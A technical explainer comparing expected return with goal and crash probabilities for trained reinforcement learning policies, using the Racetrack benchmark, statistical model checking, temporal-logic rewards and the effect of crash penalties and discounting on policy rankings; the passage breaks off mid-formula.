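# Expected return versus goal and safety probabilities as measures of a trained policy

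## Policies, returns and the properties a model checker can test

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by rewarding good results and penalising bad ones. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation the program can meet. Here the policy is usually a neural network. Researchers usually judge a policy by its mean reward per episode, or attempt at the task. Model checking, a family of methods for testing whether a system has a stated property, provides two other measures, the probability that the policy reaches its goal and the probability that it enters an unsafe state.

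Expected return and the probability of a crash can rank policies differently. In an invented example, two policies each drive a simulated car for 1,000 episodes, with a reward of +100 for reaching the finish and −50 for crashing. Policy A finishes 950 times and crashes 50 times, for a mean return of 92.5. Policy B finishes 900 times, crashes 10 times, and is still on the road when time runs out in the other 90 episodes, for a mean of 89.5. A has the higher return, but B crashes a fifth as often. Which policy is better depends on how bad a crash would be outside the simulation, and on whether someone chose −50 to reflect that or because training happened to go well with it.

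### Racetrack as a Markov decision process

Racetrack, the running example from here on, began as a pencil-and-paper game and later became a benchmark in planning and reinforcement learning. It reduces driving to one car on a grid with walls, a start line and a goal line. The car's position (x, y) and velocity (vx, vy) are pairs of whole numbers. At each step the policy chooses one of nine actions, which add −1, 0 or +1 to the velocity along each axis. The car then moves in a straight line by its new velocity. A fast car needs several steps to stop or turn, so a policy that brakes only just before a wall will hit it.

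In *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020) simulate a wet road, where the car's acceleration fails with probability 0.1 and its velocity stays the same. Other Racetrack experiments set this probability at 0.2 or 0.5. The car crashes if its line of travel leaves the map or touches a wall, and it wins if the line touches the goal first. The test covers the cells along the way as well as the landing cell, so a fast car cannot jump over a wall. For a move of three cells right and one up from (x, y), the tested cells are (x+1, y), (x+2, y+1) and (x+3, y+1).

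These rules make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions under chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, a start distribution (the probability of beginning in each state), and a transition function, which gives the probability of every next state for each state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In Racetrack, a state is a position and a velocity, and two more states represent "crashed" and "reached the goal". For example, if the car is at (3, 5) with velocity (1, 0) and the policy accelerates to the right on the wet road, the velocity becomes (2, 0) with probability 0.9 and the car lands on (5, 5), or it stays at (1, 0) with probability 0.1 and the car lands on (4, 5).

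The same network can have quite different scores under different start distributions, because a car that starts near the goal has less road on which to go wrong. This effect is easy to overlook. In the ordinary game the car starts at rest on the start line, but many experiments start it at rest on a random free cell, and some also give it a random velocity.

An episode runs from the start state until the process reaches a terminal state (here the goal or a crash) or a step limit. If R₁, R₂, … are the rewards at steps 1, 2, … and the episode ends at step T, its return is

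G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1) R_T.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the first reward counts in full and a reward at step T is multiplied by γ^(T−1). With γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of rewards, as in the scores of policies A and B above. The expected return is the mean of the return G over the randomness of the start state, the environment and, if it randomises, the policy.

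A Markov decision process on its own has no crash probability, since it leaves the actions open. Fixing a policy closes them. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ becomes

P_π(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

For a network that always picks the same action in the same state, the sum over actions has a single term. The result is the induced Markov chain, a random process with no decisions. Expected return is the mean return over runs of this chain, and goal probability is the chance that a run reaches the goal.

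### Two properties and three outcomes

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for order in time, and model checkers take their properties in this form. Two formulas are enough here:

- ◇ unsafe, or "eventually unsafe", is true of a run if some state in it is unsafe.
- ¬unsafe U goal, or "not unsafe until goal", is true of a run if it reaches a goal state and no state before that is unsafe.

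In Racetrack, "unsafe" means crashed. Each formula is either true or false on a single run. The unsafe probability is the probability that a run of the induced Markov chain satisfies the first formula, and the goal probability is the probability that it satisfies the second. Either formula can include a step limit, such as "within 100 steps", and the probability then applies only to that limit.

A Racetrack episode ends at the goal, in a crash, or at the step limit with neither, which makes it an undecided run. No episode can end in two of these ways, so

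goal probability + unsafe probability + undecided probability = 1,

with all three taken at the same limit. The equation relies on the episode stopping at the goal. In a task that carries on afterwards, a robot could deliver its parcel and then fall down the stairs. Both formulas would be true of that run, and the three numbers could add up to more than 1.

The split shows that avoiding crashes is a much weaker requirement than reaching the goal. A goal probability of 0.95 caps the crash probability at 0.05, but a crash probability of 0.01 is compatible with any goal probability from 0 to 0.99. A car that never leaves the start line, for example, never crashes and never reaches the goal. Policies A and B are a milder case. If we take their observed shares as the true probabilities, A has 0.95, 0.05 and 0 for goal, crash and undecided, and B has 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Crash probability favours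 B, while goal probability and the mean score favour A. So two properties tested by model checking can rank policies differently, and one of them can agree with the reward. Reporting only one of the two probabilities implies a judgement about how bad it is to neither crash nor reach the goal.

### Exact and statistical model checking

Exact model checking computes the probability numerically from the whole state space. The goal probability from state s, written x(s), is 1 in goal states and 0 in unsafe states and in any state that cannot reach the goal. Everywhere else it is the average over the next states, x(s) = Σ P_π(s → s′) · x(s′). In a made-up chain with two ordinary states, the car moves from the first to the second with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. From the second it reaches the goal with probability 0.8, crashes with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability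 0.1. The second state then satisfies x₂ = 0.8 + 0.1x₂, so x₂ = 8/9, and the first has x₁ = 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The crash probability from the first state, computed the same way, is 0.2. The two add up to 1, so without a step limit the probability that a run never reaches the goal or crashes is 0.

On large models, a tool usually solves these equations by starting from rough values and averaging repeatedly until they converge. It can also ignore the policy and choose the best action in every state, which gives the highest goal probability any policy could achieve. This maximum is a useful reference point because on a slippery map even an optimal policy sometimes hits a wall. The drawback is that the models can be very large. A Racetrack map of 30 by 33 cells has millions of states once velocities are included, and a grid five times as fine along each axis has almost 150 million.

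Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a formula holds by simulation instead of computing it exactly. It generates many independent runs of the Markov chain, marks each run 1 if the formula is true of it and 0 if not, and averages the marks. The memory it needs does not grow with the state space. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues describe in *PyDSMC* how the same procedure handles expected return, with each run contributing its discounted sum of rewards in place of a 1 or a 0. Unlike casually running the simulator a few times, statistical model checking provides a stated error margin with a stated confidence.

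The procedure also needs a fixed policy. Research papers often use the training curve, a plot of mean return against training time, to measure a policy's quality. But the episodes behind that curve include random exploratory actions, and the network's weights change over the episodes being averaged. Gros and colleagues therefore ran separate evaluation episodes with learning and exploration switched off, and the training curves mostly fell outside the resulting confidence intervals. Before comparing expected return with goal probability, it is therefore worth checking whether the reported return is the expected return of any single policy.

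### Deep statistical model checking

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, combined the statistical method with a trained neural network. They call the network a "determinizer" of the Markov decision process, because it settles every choice that the model leaves open. Training happens beforehand, by whatever method, and the analysis does not alter the network. The procedure is then as follows:

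1. Draw a start state, or fix one.
2. Pass the current state to the network and read off the action it returns.
3. Draw the next state from the model's transition probabilities for that action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run reaches the goal, an unsafe state or the step limit.
5. Evaluate the formula on the finished run and record 1 or 0.
6. Generate further runs until the estimate meets the required error margin.

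In the Racetrack experiments, the network receives 15 numbers: position, velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each and one output per action. The procedure does not depend on these details because it treats the network as a black box and uses only its outputs. Much other work on verifying neural networks examines a single decision, with one input and one output, which is of little use for predicting where a car will be forty moves later.

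One complication arises in models that forbid some actions in some states, since nothing stops a network from returning a forbidden one. The method sends such a run to a special "stalled" state from which it never leaves. A stalled run is no crash, but it does not reach the goal either, so it lowers the goal probability and leaves the unsafe probability alone. (In Racetrack all nine actions are always available.)

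Because the start state can be fixed, the analysis can also show where a policy is weak. *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a plain-language account of the method by the research project Perspicuous Computing, includes a heat map that colours each cell of a track by the probability of safely reaching the goal from there. The probabilities are lower on the left side, which suggests where to train further. A single average over the start distribution would not show this difference.

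The results hold for the model and apply to a real system only as far as the model resembles it. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the method also requires a formal, executable model of the task, and that the implementation they reviewed accepts only models in JANI, a format shared by several model checkers. Most reinforcement learning benchmarks are ordinary simulators with no such model. The PyDSMC tool does not need one, because it runs on any environment with the Gymnasium interface, the common programming standard for such simulators. But a black-box simulator does not expose its transition probabilities, so exact model checking cannot compute the best achievable goal probability for comparison.

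### The reward behind the training

The obvious reward for maximizing goal probability is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, but on a large map an untrained policy almost never reaches the goal. Nearly every episode therefore returns 0 and gives the network nothing to learn from. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, give this as the reason for the usual substitute, which is a positive reward at the goal, a negative one for a crash and zero otherwise.

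In Racetrack, the usual rewards are +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99. The crash penalty varies between studies, and Gros and colleagues set it at −20. No term rewards speed directly, but the discount favors finishing early because an earlier finish keeps more of the 100 points. In their 2020 comparison, Gros and colleagues also tried to encourage speed more directly with a small penalty for every step, and found that training then converged very poorly. These values were therefore chosen mostly because they made learning work, and the ratio of 100 to 50 doesn't reflect a considered judgment that two crashes cancel one success.

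The table works out what single runs contribute to each measure under the usual reward.

| Run | Discounted return | Eventually unsafe | Not unsafe until goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at step 10 | 91.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal at step 40 | 67.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Crash at step 10 | −45.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Crash at step 40 | −33.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither formula depends on when a run ends unless it includes a step limit, while the return combines the outcome and its timing in one number. The last row also depends on a detail of the reward. One later version adds −5 for every step that leaves the state unchanged, to discourage standing still. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that stays parked forever then gets a return of about −500, ten times the crash penalty. A car that drives in circles also never crashes or reaches the goal, but it still gets 0 because its state changes at every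 step.

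## When an expected return equals a goal probability

Goal probability is itself an expected return, under one particular reward. Suppose the car earns 1 when it first enters a goal state and 0 at every other step, the episode ends at any goal or unsafe state, and there is no discounting. A run that reaches the goal safely then has a return of 1. Every other run has a return of 0, whether it crashes or just keeps driving. The return G takes only these two values, so

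expected return = 1 · P(G = 1) + 0 · P(G = 0) = P(G = 1) = goal probability.

The equality holds for every policy and every start distribution. With a step limit, the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal within that limit. All the conditions are needed. If the episode continued after a crash, a car that went through a wall and on to the finish would still receive the reward of 1. If it continued after the goal and gave a reward of 1 for each further visit, the return would equal the number of visits. With discounting, a late success would add less than 1 to the return.

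The unsafe probability works the same way. A reward of −1 on first entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise has an expected return of minus the unsafe probability, so the policy that maximises it has the lowest chance of crashing. (In a task that carries on after the goal, the episode has to carry on too.)

In the opening example, policy A had the higher goal probability and policy B had the lower crash probability. Both measures are expected returns, so the dispute between return and safety is about which reward to average.

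If the reward of 1 counts as the value of the goal, the expected return from state s satisfies the same equation as x(s) in exact model checking. Without discounting, however, these equations can have several solutions. A model checker rules out the wrong ones by setting x to 0 in every state from which the goal cannot be reached. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot do this, and Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that it may converge to a bad policy as a result.

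Suppose a car can either go, which reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise crashes, or wait, which changes nothing. Without discounting, the best value satisfies v = max(0.8, v), which is true of every number from 0.8 upwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return for each state and action, might start with all its estimates at 1. Its estimate for "wait" would then stay at 1, so the car could wait forever and never reach the goal. With γ = 0.99 the equation becomes v = max(0.8, 0.99v), whose only solution is 0.8. Discounting during training is therefore useful even when it doesn't matter how soon the car arrives.

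### Tasks with several stages

Many requirements concern the order of events, such as "visit A, then B, and never C". No single state of the environment shows whether a robot has met this one. The usual solution is to run the policy alongside an automaton, a small machine with finitely many states that reads the run and tracks progress:

| Automaton state | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters C |
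|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | Waiting for B | No change | Failed |
| Waiting for B | No change | Done | Failed |

"Done" is the accepting state. The episode ends at "done" or "failed", and the robot earns 1 on entering "done" and 0 otherwise. We can treat each pair of a robot position and an automaton state as one state of a larger Markov decision process, called the product. Reaching "done" is then an ordinary goal, and the proof above applies unchanged.

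In a made-up layout, the robot starts at a junction with A to the left and B to the right. Each move out of the junction slips into C with probability 0.1, and from A or B the robot always returns to the junction. The best policy turns left until the automaton has recorded a visit to A, then right, so its success probability and expected return are both 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A policy that depends only on the robot's position has to treat every visit to the junction the same way. If it always turns in the same direction, it never finishes the task. The best such policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each visit and succeeds with probability about 0.67. The automaton's state therefore has to be an input to the policy as well as to the reward.

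A reward machine is an automaton that hands out rewards as it changes state. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, note that taking the product of the environment and a reward machine turns the machine into an ordinary reward function and leaves the value of every policy the same. The product has a larger state space than the environment. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' case studies, a robot has to check on a baby, return to its charger, alert an adult if the baby wakes, and stay out of a danger zone. The automaton for these rules has 47 states, so its product with a grid of 20 cells has 940 states.

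### Tasks that never end

The robot above is finished once it reaches B. If it has to patrol between A and B forever, no finite part of a run can prove success. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such requirements. It contains the two formulas used so far and adds operators such as "always" and "next". Automata for infinite runs commonly use the Büchi condition, which accepts a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. These automata can express the omega-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express.

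Giving a reward of 1 at each accepting transition (a step on which the automaton registers progress) and maximising the average can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the property. The property only requires that accepting transitions never stop, but the average also depends on how often they occur. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. One always makes an accepting transition every ten steps, so its average reward is 0.1 and it satisfies the property with probability 1. With probability 0.5, the other makes an accepting transition at every step, and otherwise it never makes any. Its average reward is 0.5 and it satisfies the property with probability 0.5.

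They also found a fault in an earlier scheme by Sadigh and colleagues, which derived several separate reward functions from a different kind of automaton. In the counterexample, an agent on a two-by-two grid has to settle in either of two good cells and never enter the bad one. It always succeeds if it moves once and then rests. But each reward function gives reward in only one of the good cells, so the agent leaves the other good cell and risks entering the bad one. When the two possible moves are equally likely, the best policy under either reward function succeeds with probability 2/3.

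Hahn and colleagues' own construction adds a terminal state, the sink, to the product. Every accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues with probability ζ, and only reaching the sink gives a reward. A run that would make infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1. A run that would make only k accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1 − ζ^k. That probability is an error, because such a run does not satisfy the property. For k = 20, the error is 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999. They prove that above some threshold for ζ, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the probability of satisfying the original property.

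Bozkurt and colleagues get a similar result with two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and have discount factor γ_B, while all other states give no reward and have discount factor γ, which is much closer to 1. A run that stays in accepting states forever has a return of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. As both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the expected return of any policy approaches its satisfaction probability.

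A test of this used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 with a robot that moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. From one corner, the shortest route to a safe resting place has a 0.2 chance of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy took a longer route that almost surely avoids every unsafe cell.

### Why no discount factor is safe in advance

Both theorems say that a good enough parameter exists, but not what it is. Hahn and colleagues' proof shows what it depends on. It is enough that

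(1 − ζ) · f < d,

where f is the largest number of accepting transitions that any policy makes on average before its long-run behaviour is settled, and d is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 20 and d is 0.01, for instance, any ζ above 0.9995 will do. But f and d both depend on the transition probabilities, and the learner is there precisely because nobody knows those. Bozkurt and colleagues' threshold for γ depends on a similar gap.

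The inequality is not needed when some policy can satisfy the property with probability 1, because then every ζ works in theory. In practice, learning can still fail when ζ is low. In one test, Hahn and colleagues built a model with two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all along it but then reaches a dead end. The second has accepting transitions only at its end, where they continue forever. At low values of ζ, Q-learning with 20,000 episodes gave the two chains the same estimated value, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. Its success probability jumped to 1 only when ζ was close to 1.

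Alur and colleagues prove that the problem already exists for the plain property "eventually reach the goal". Their counterexample gives the agent two options. A quick gamble reaches the goal in one step with probability p and otherwise fails for good. A slow option moves to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with a small probability q at each step. The slow option has a goal probability of 1. Under a reward of 1 at the goal, its discounted value is

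γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the slow option's expected discounted return is about 0.09, so a gamble with p = 0.5 scores more than five times as high. The slow option scores higher only if γ is above 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.999 here and about 0.999999 when q = 0.000001. For any γ below 1 that the designer picks, the gamble scores higher in environments where q is small enough.

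Their theorem covers more than this one reward. For any discounted reward machine, or even a reward that depends on the whole history, some transition probabilities make the policy with the highest expected return fall short of the highest goal probability. This holds even if the designer knows all the states and actions, and the same is true for safety. The result is consistent with the proof at the start of the section, which uses no discounting. A discount factor may still work in one known environment, where someone can calculate how close to 1 it must be.

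### Average reward instead of discounting

Another way to score an infinite run is its long-run average, the mean reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. A finite delay in reaching the goal doesn't change this average. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. The long-run average is 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 if it never does, so its expected value is exactly the goal probability, with no parameter to choose. Swapping the 0s and 1s, and replacing the goal with the unsafe states, gives the safety probability.

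Recurring tasks such as "visit b infinitely often" are harder. Alur and colleagues show that no reward machine for this task works in every environment if it reads only labels such as "b is true here". They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could work. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove that such a machine exists for every omega-regular property. Its best policies under average reward also maximise the probability of the property, and building it does not require the transition probabilities.

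The machine's memory is essential. In Le and colleagues' example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its single visit the car idles forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for idling, the same as for a car that never visits the station. A reward that depends only on the current transition therefore cannot distinguish success from failure, but a machine that counts visits can do so by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

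Le and colleagues also show how to learn such policies by approximately solving a series of discounted problems. The method converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but it doesn't guarantee how good the policy is after any given number of steps. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) covers average reward for continuing tasks, which do not divide into episodes.

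### What a learner can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that most temporal properties allow no guarantee after finitely many steps, whatever the reward. They use the standard "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which requires that after a number of samples known in advance, the learned policy is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on its transition probabilities. They show that an LTL property allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

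The proof uses pairs of environments that look identical until a rare event happens. In the simplest pair, the agent has two actions, and both usually leave it where it is. With probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the two environments differ only in which action is which. An agent that has not yet seen either event can only guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

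N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this pair, including Bozkurt and colleagues' method, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

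Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative half for safety properties, and their argument shows why discounting is useful for learning algorithms. Suppose a car has either no chance of crashing or a one-in-a-million chance at each step. No realistic amount of training data would distinguish the two cases. Yet the probability of never crashing is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, because even a tiny constant risk makes a crash almost certain over an infinite drive. A discounted return barely changes between the cases, since it gives almost no weight to the distant future. This insensitivity allows learning algorithms to have guarantees for discounted rewards, but it also makes a discounted reward different from the probability of never crashing.

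A step limit removes most of the difficulty for a task like Racetrack. "Reach the goal within 100 steps without crashing" is settled after 100 steps, so it is learnable under Yang and colleagues' theorem. In the one-in-a-million example, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.9999, close to the perfectly safe car's chance of 1. The theorem is also about finding a good policy, and testing one that is already trained is a separate, easier problem.

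### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) studied tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current transition, can capture. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has a suitable reward and construct it if so. One of their counterexamples, which Bowling and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, has two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches. The two policies have equal returns under every reward, so no reward can rank one above the other.

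*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers three more practical kinds of task: those with several objectives, those where the attitude to risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

A Markov reward can express a plain goal or safety probability. The reward of 1 at the goal is Markov, and its expected return equals the goal probability for every policy, so both measures rank all policies the same way. A staged task such as "A, then B, never C" also has a Markov reward once the state includes the automaton. The limits on expressing these probabilities come from discounting and unknown transition probabilities.

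An expected return that combines the two probabilities may not rank policies as intended. Suppose policies should be ranked by crash probability, lowest first, with goal probability used only to break ties. A reward of +1 for the goal and −1,000 for a crash doesn't guarantee this order. It ranks a policy with goal probability 0.9 and crash probability 0.0101 above one with 0.5 and 0.0100, because the extra 0.4 from the goal outweighs the extra 0.1 lost to crashes. A large enough penalty corrects this case, but the ranking can still fail when the crash probabilities are closer together.

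### Why training seldom uses the faithful reward

A reward of 1 at the goal measures exactly what the designer wants, but an untrained policy on a large map almost never earns it. Suppose the car reaches the goal in one episode out of 100,000. After 10,000 episodes, there is still about a 90% chance that it has never earned a reward. Until the car first reaches the goal, Q-learning that starts with estimates of 0 only averages zeros, so its estimates stay at 0. Methods that adjust the policy directly, by making well-rewarded actions more likely, can't improve it either, because every action has earned the same reward.

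An untrained car hits walls constantly, so a crash reward of −1 per crash gives it plenty to learn from, but it can learn to avoid crashes by staying parked. Adding the crash reward to the goal reward partly solves the problems of each, which helps explain the usual Racetrack reward.

The automaton-based rewards are also scarce, and raising ζ toward 1 to make them more accurate makes them scarcer. In Hahn and colleagues' construction, a run that keeps taking accepting transitions needs 1/(1 − ζ) of them on average before it reaches the sink and earns its reward. This average is 100 at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. A follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), identifies late rewards and the long episodes they require as the method's drawback. It proposes giving rewards earlier and shows that the new scheme is equivalent to a form of discounting.

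Designers train with a crash penalty to provide an early signal, a discount factor to make the value equations well behaved, and often extra rewards for progress. Each can change which policy has the highest expected return. Evaluation doesn't need any of them, because the policy is no longer learning. Someone who trained a car with +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing can score the finished policy on the same test runs with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

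## What crash penalties and discounting do to the ranking

Racetrack cars usually earn +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing. More generally, suppose a car earns +a at the goal, −b for a crash and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, each run has a return of a, −b or 0, so

expected return = a · (goal probability) − b · (crash probability).

Only the ratio b/a affects the ranking. Rewards of +2 and −1 give the same ranking as +100 and −50, because they make every return 50 times smaller.

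### Trading crashes for successes

With a goal reward of a = 100 and a crash penalty of b = 50, one extra success makes up for two extra crashes. For example, a policy with goal probability 0.90 and crash probability 0.02 has an expected return of 89. So does a policy with goal probability 0.95 and crash probability 0.12, which crashes six times as often. If we plot policies with crash probability on the horizontal axis and goal probability on the vertical axis, all policies with a return of 89 lie on a straight line with slope b/a = 1/2. Policies with higher returns lie on parallel lines above it.

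Suppose a bold policy has a higher goal probability than a cautious one, by Δg, and also a higher crash probability, by Δc. The bold policy has the higher return if

a · Δg > b · Δc, or equivalently Δg/Δc > b/a.

If Δg/Δc is above b/a, ranking by return reverses the ranking by crash probability. If it is below b/a, the cautious policy has the higher return, so the ranking by goal probability is reversed instead. In the opening example, policy A's goal probability is 0.05 higher than B's and its crash probability is 0.04 higher, so Δg/Δc is 1.25. With a goal reward of 100, A has the higher return for any crash penalty below 125. With a penalty of 200, A's mean return is 85 and B's is 88.

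The undiscounted return can rank two policies in the opposite order from the goal probability or the safety probability, but never from both. If one policy succeeds more often and crashes less often, its return is higher for every positive a and b.

A reversal also requires the two policies to differ in how often they leave runs undecided. The goal, crash and undecided probabilities add up to 1, so a policy that both succeeds more and crashes more must leave fewer runs undecided. If two policies have the same undecided probability u, then a policy with goal probability g has crash probability 1 − u − g and expected return (a + b)g − b(1 − u). This return rises with g, so return, goal probability and crash probability all rank the two policies the same way, however large the penalty is.

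Some policies can't come first under any penalty. Add a policy C to the opening example, with goal probability 0.92 and crash probability 0.03. Someone who accepts at most 3% crashes and otherwise wants as many successes as possible would choose C. But C has a higher return than A only if b/a is above 1.5, and a higher return than B only if b/a is below 1. In the plot, C lies just below the line that joins A and B. (Choosing between A and B by a coin flip before each episode would match C's crash probability and give a goal probability of 0.925, so C is only the right choice if such mixing is off the table.)

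### Standing still, circling and crashing quickly

A parked car has a return of 0 under these rewards. Suppose the car instead attempts the track, reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is ap − b(1 − p), which is above 0 only if

p > b/(a + b).

For a goal reward of +a and a crash reward of −b, the indifference point is b/(a + b). It is 1/3 for rewards of +100 and −50, and about 0.91 for +100 and −1,000. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) uses +1 and −1 in MiniGrid, a benchmark where an agent crosses a grid with randomly moving obstacles, so the indifference point there is 1/2. If some runs end without reaching the goal or crashing, the formula applies to the share of successes among the other runs.

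Gros and colleagues found that Racetrack cars learned to stand still or drive in circles when crash penalties were large, and to crash quickly when they were small. They give no figures for either effect, so any explanation is partly a guess, but the indifference point accounts well for the effect of large penalties. A half-trained car that reaches the goal in 60% of its attempts and crashes in the rest has an expected return of 40 with a penalty of 50, and −340 with a penalty of 1,000. With the larger penalty, it would get a higher return by staying parked. But a car that stops attempting the track also stops collecting the experience it needs to raise its success rate above 91%, where driving has a higher expected return than staying parked.

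More training does not always help. On a slippery map, there may be cells from which every attempt to reach the goal succeeds with probability at most 0.8 and otherwise ends in a crash. With a crash penalty of 1,000, staying in those cells maximises expected return, so a perfect learning algorithm would learn to stay there.

Under the plain reward, parking and circling both return 0. The later reward adds a −5 penalty for standing still, which makes circling better than parking. Circling is the only effect of high crash penalties that *DSMC Evaluation Stages* mentions. The −5 penalty strongly discourages parking, but the success rate must still exceed 1/3 for driving to the goal to beat circling.

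The quick crashes are harder to explain, because under the plain reward a crash with no chance of success is always worse than parking, however small the penalty. A small penalty makes reckless driving worthwhile only if the car succeeds often enough. With a penalty of 5, the indifference point is about 0.05, so a car that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a positive return. Discounting doesn't explain the quick crashes either, because it penalizes a late crash less than an early one. A car that heads straight for the nearest wall needs some other incentive, such as a penalty for every step that the episode continues. The −5 for standing still is one example. After 11 steps the parked car has lost about 52 points, more than it would lose in an immediate crash. The small penalty for every step that Gros and colleagues tried also favors ending the episode early. It is unclear whether either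 of these penalties, or poor value estimates in the network, caused the quick crashes they saw.

### A fast policy and a slow one

Without discounting, a policy that succeeds more often and crashes less often always has the higher return. Discounting removes this guarantee. In another invented example, a slow policy reaches the goal with probability 0.99, at step 61, and crashes with probability 0.01, at step 31. A fast policy reaches the goal with probability 0.90, at step 31, and crashes with probability 0.10, at step 16. With rewards of +100 and −50 and no discounting, the slow policy has a return of 98.5 and the fast one 85. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

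slow: 100 · 0.99 · 0.99⁶⁰ − 50 · 0.01 · 0.99³⁰ ≈ 53.8

fast: 100 · 0.90 · 0.99³⁰ − 50 · 0.10 · 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 62.3.

The fast policy now has the higher return, although it crashes ten times as often. The slow policy arrives 30 steps later, which reduces its goal reward by about 26%, and its higher success rate doesn't make up for this loss. If we raise the fast policy's crash probability and lower its goal probability by the same amount, it keeps the higher return until it crashes in about 17% of runs.

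Discounting has the same effect on the expected return as stopping runs at random. If each run stopped with probability 0.01 after every step, with no further reward, the expected undiscounted return would equal the expected discounted return at γ = 0.99 without the stopping. The slow policy would reach the goal in 54% of runs, crash in 0.7% and stop before doing either in 45%. For the fast policy, the figures would be 67%, 9% and 25%. In reality, every run of both policies reaches the goal or crashes, so discounting in effect adds unfinished runs, and it adds more for the slow policy.

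The ranking depends on the discount factor as follows:

| Discount factor | Slow policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.0005 | −0.06 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 17.0 |
| 0.99 | 53.8 | 62.3 |
| 0.995 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| 0.999 | 92.7 | 82.4 |
| 1 | 98.5 | 85.0 |

The ranking changes twice as the discount factor varies, at about 0.82 and just below 0.995. At 0.80, the goal rewards are discounted to almost nothing, so the fast policy ranks lower because it crashes earlier and more often.

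Discounting also moves the indifference point, because crashes and successes happen at different times. If a successful attempt takes 61 steps and a failed one crashes at step 31, the indifference point for +100 and −50 rises from 0.33 to 0.40 at γ = 0.99. A crash at step 100 lowers the return by only about 18 points, so a car that is bound to crash gets a higher return if it crashes later.

According to *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, crashes are "more tolerable" under the Racetrack reward than under goal probability. Leaving aside the penalty for standing still, only discounting can explain this, because without discounting a policy with a lower goal probability can have a higher return only if it crashes less.

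### Discount factors close enough to 1

A preference for speed is harmless if it only decides between equally successful policies. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study when this is the case for tasks with a reward of 1 for success, 0 otherwise and a limit of H steps. If p is the success probability and L is the mean length of successful runs, they show that

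discounted return ≈ p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

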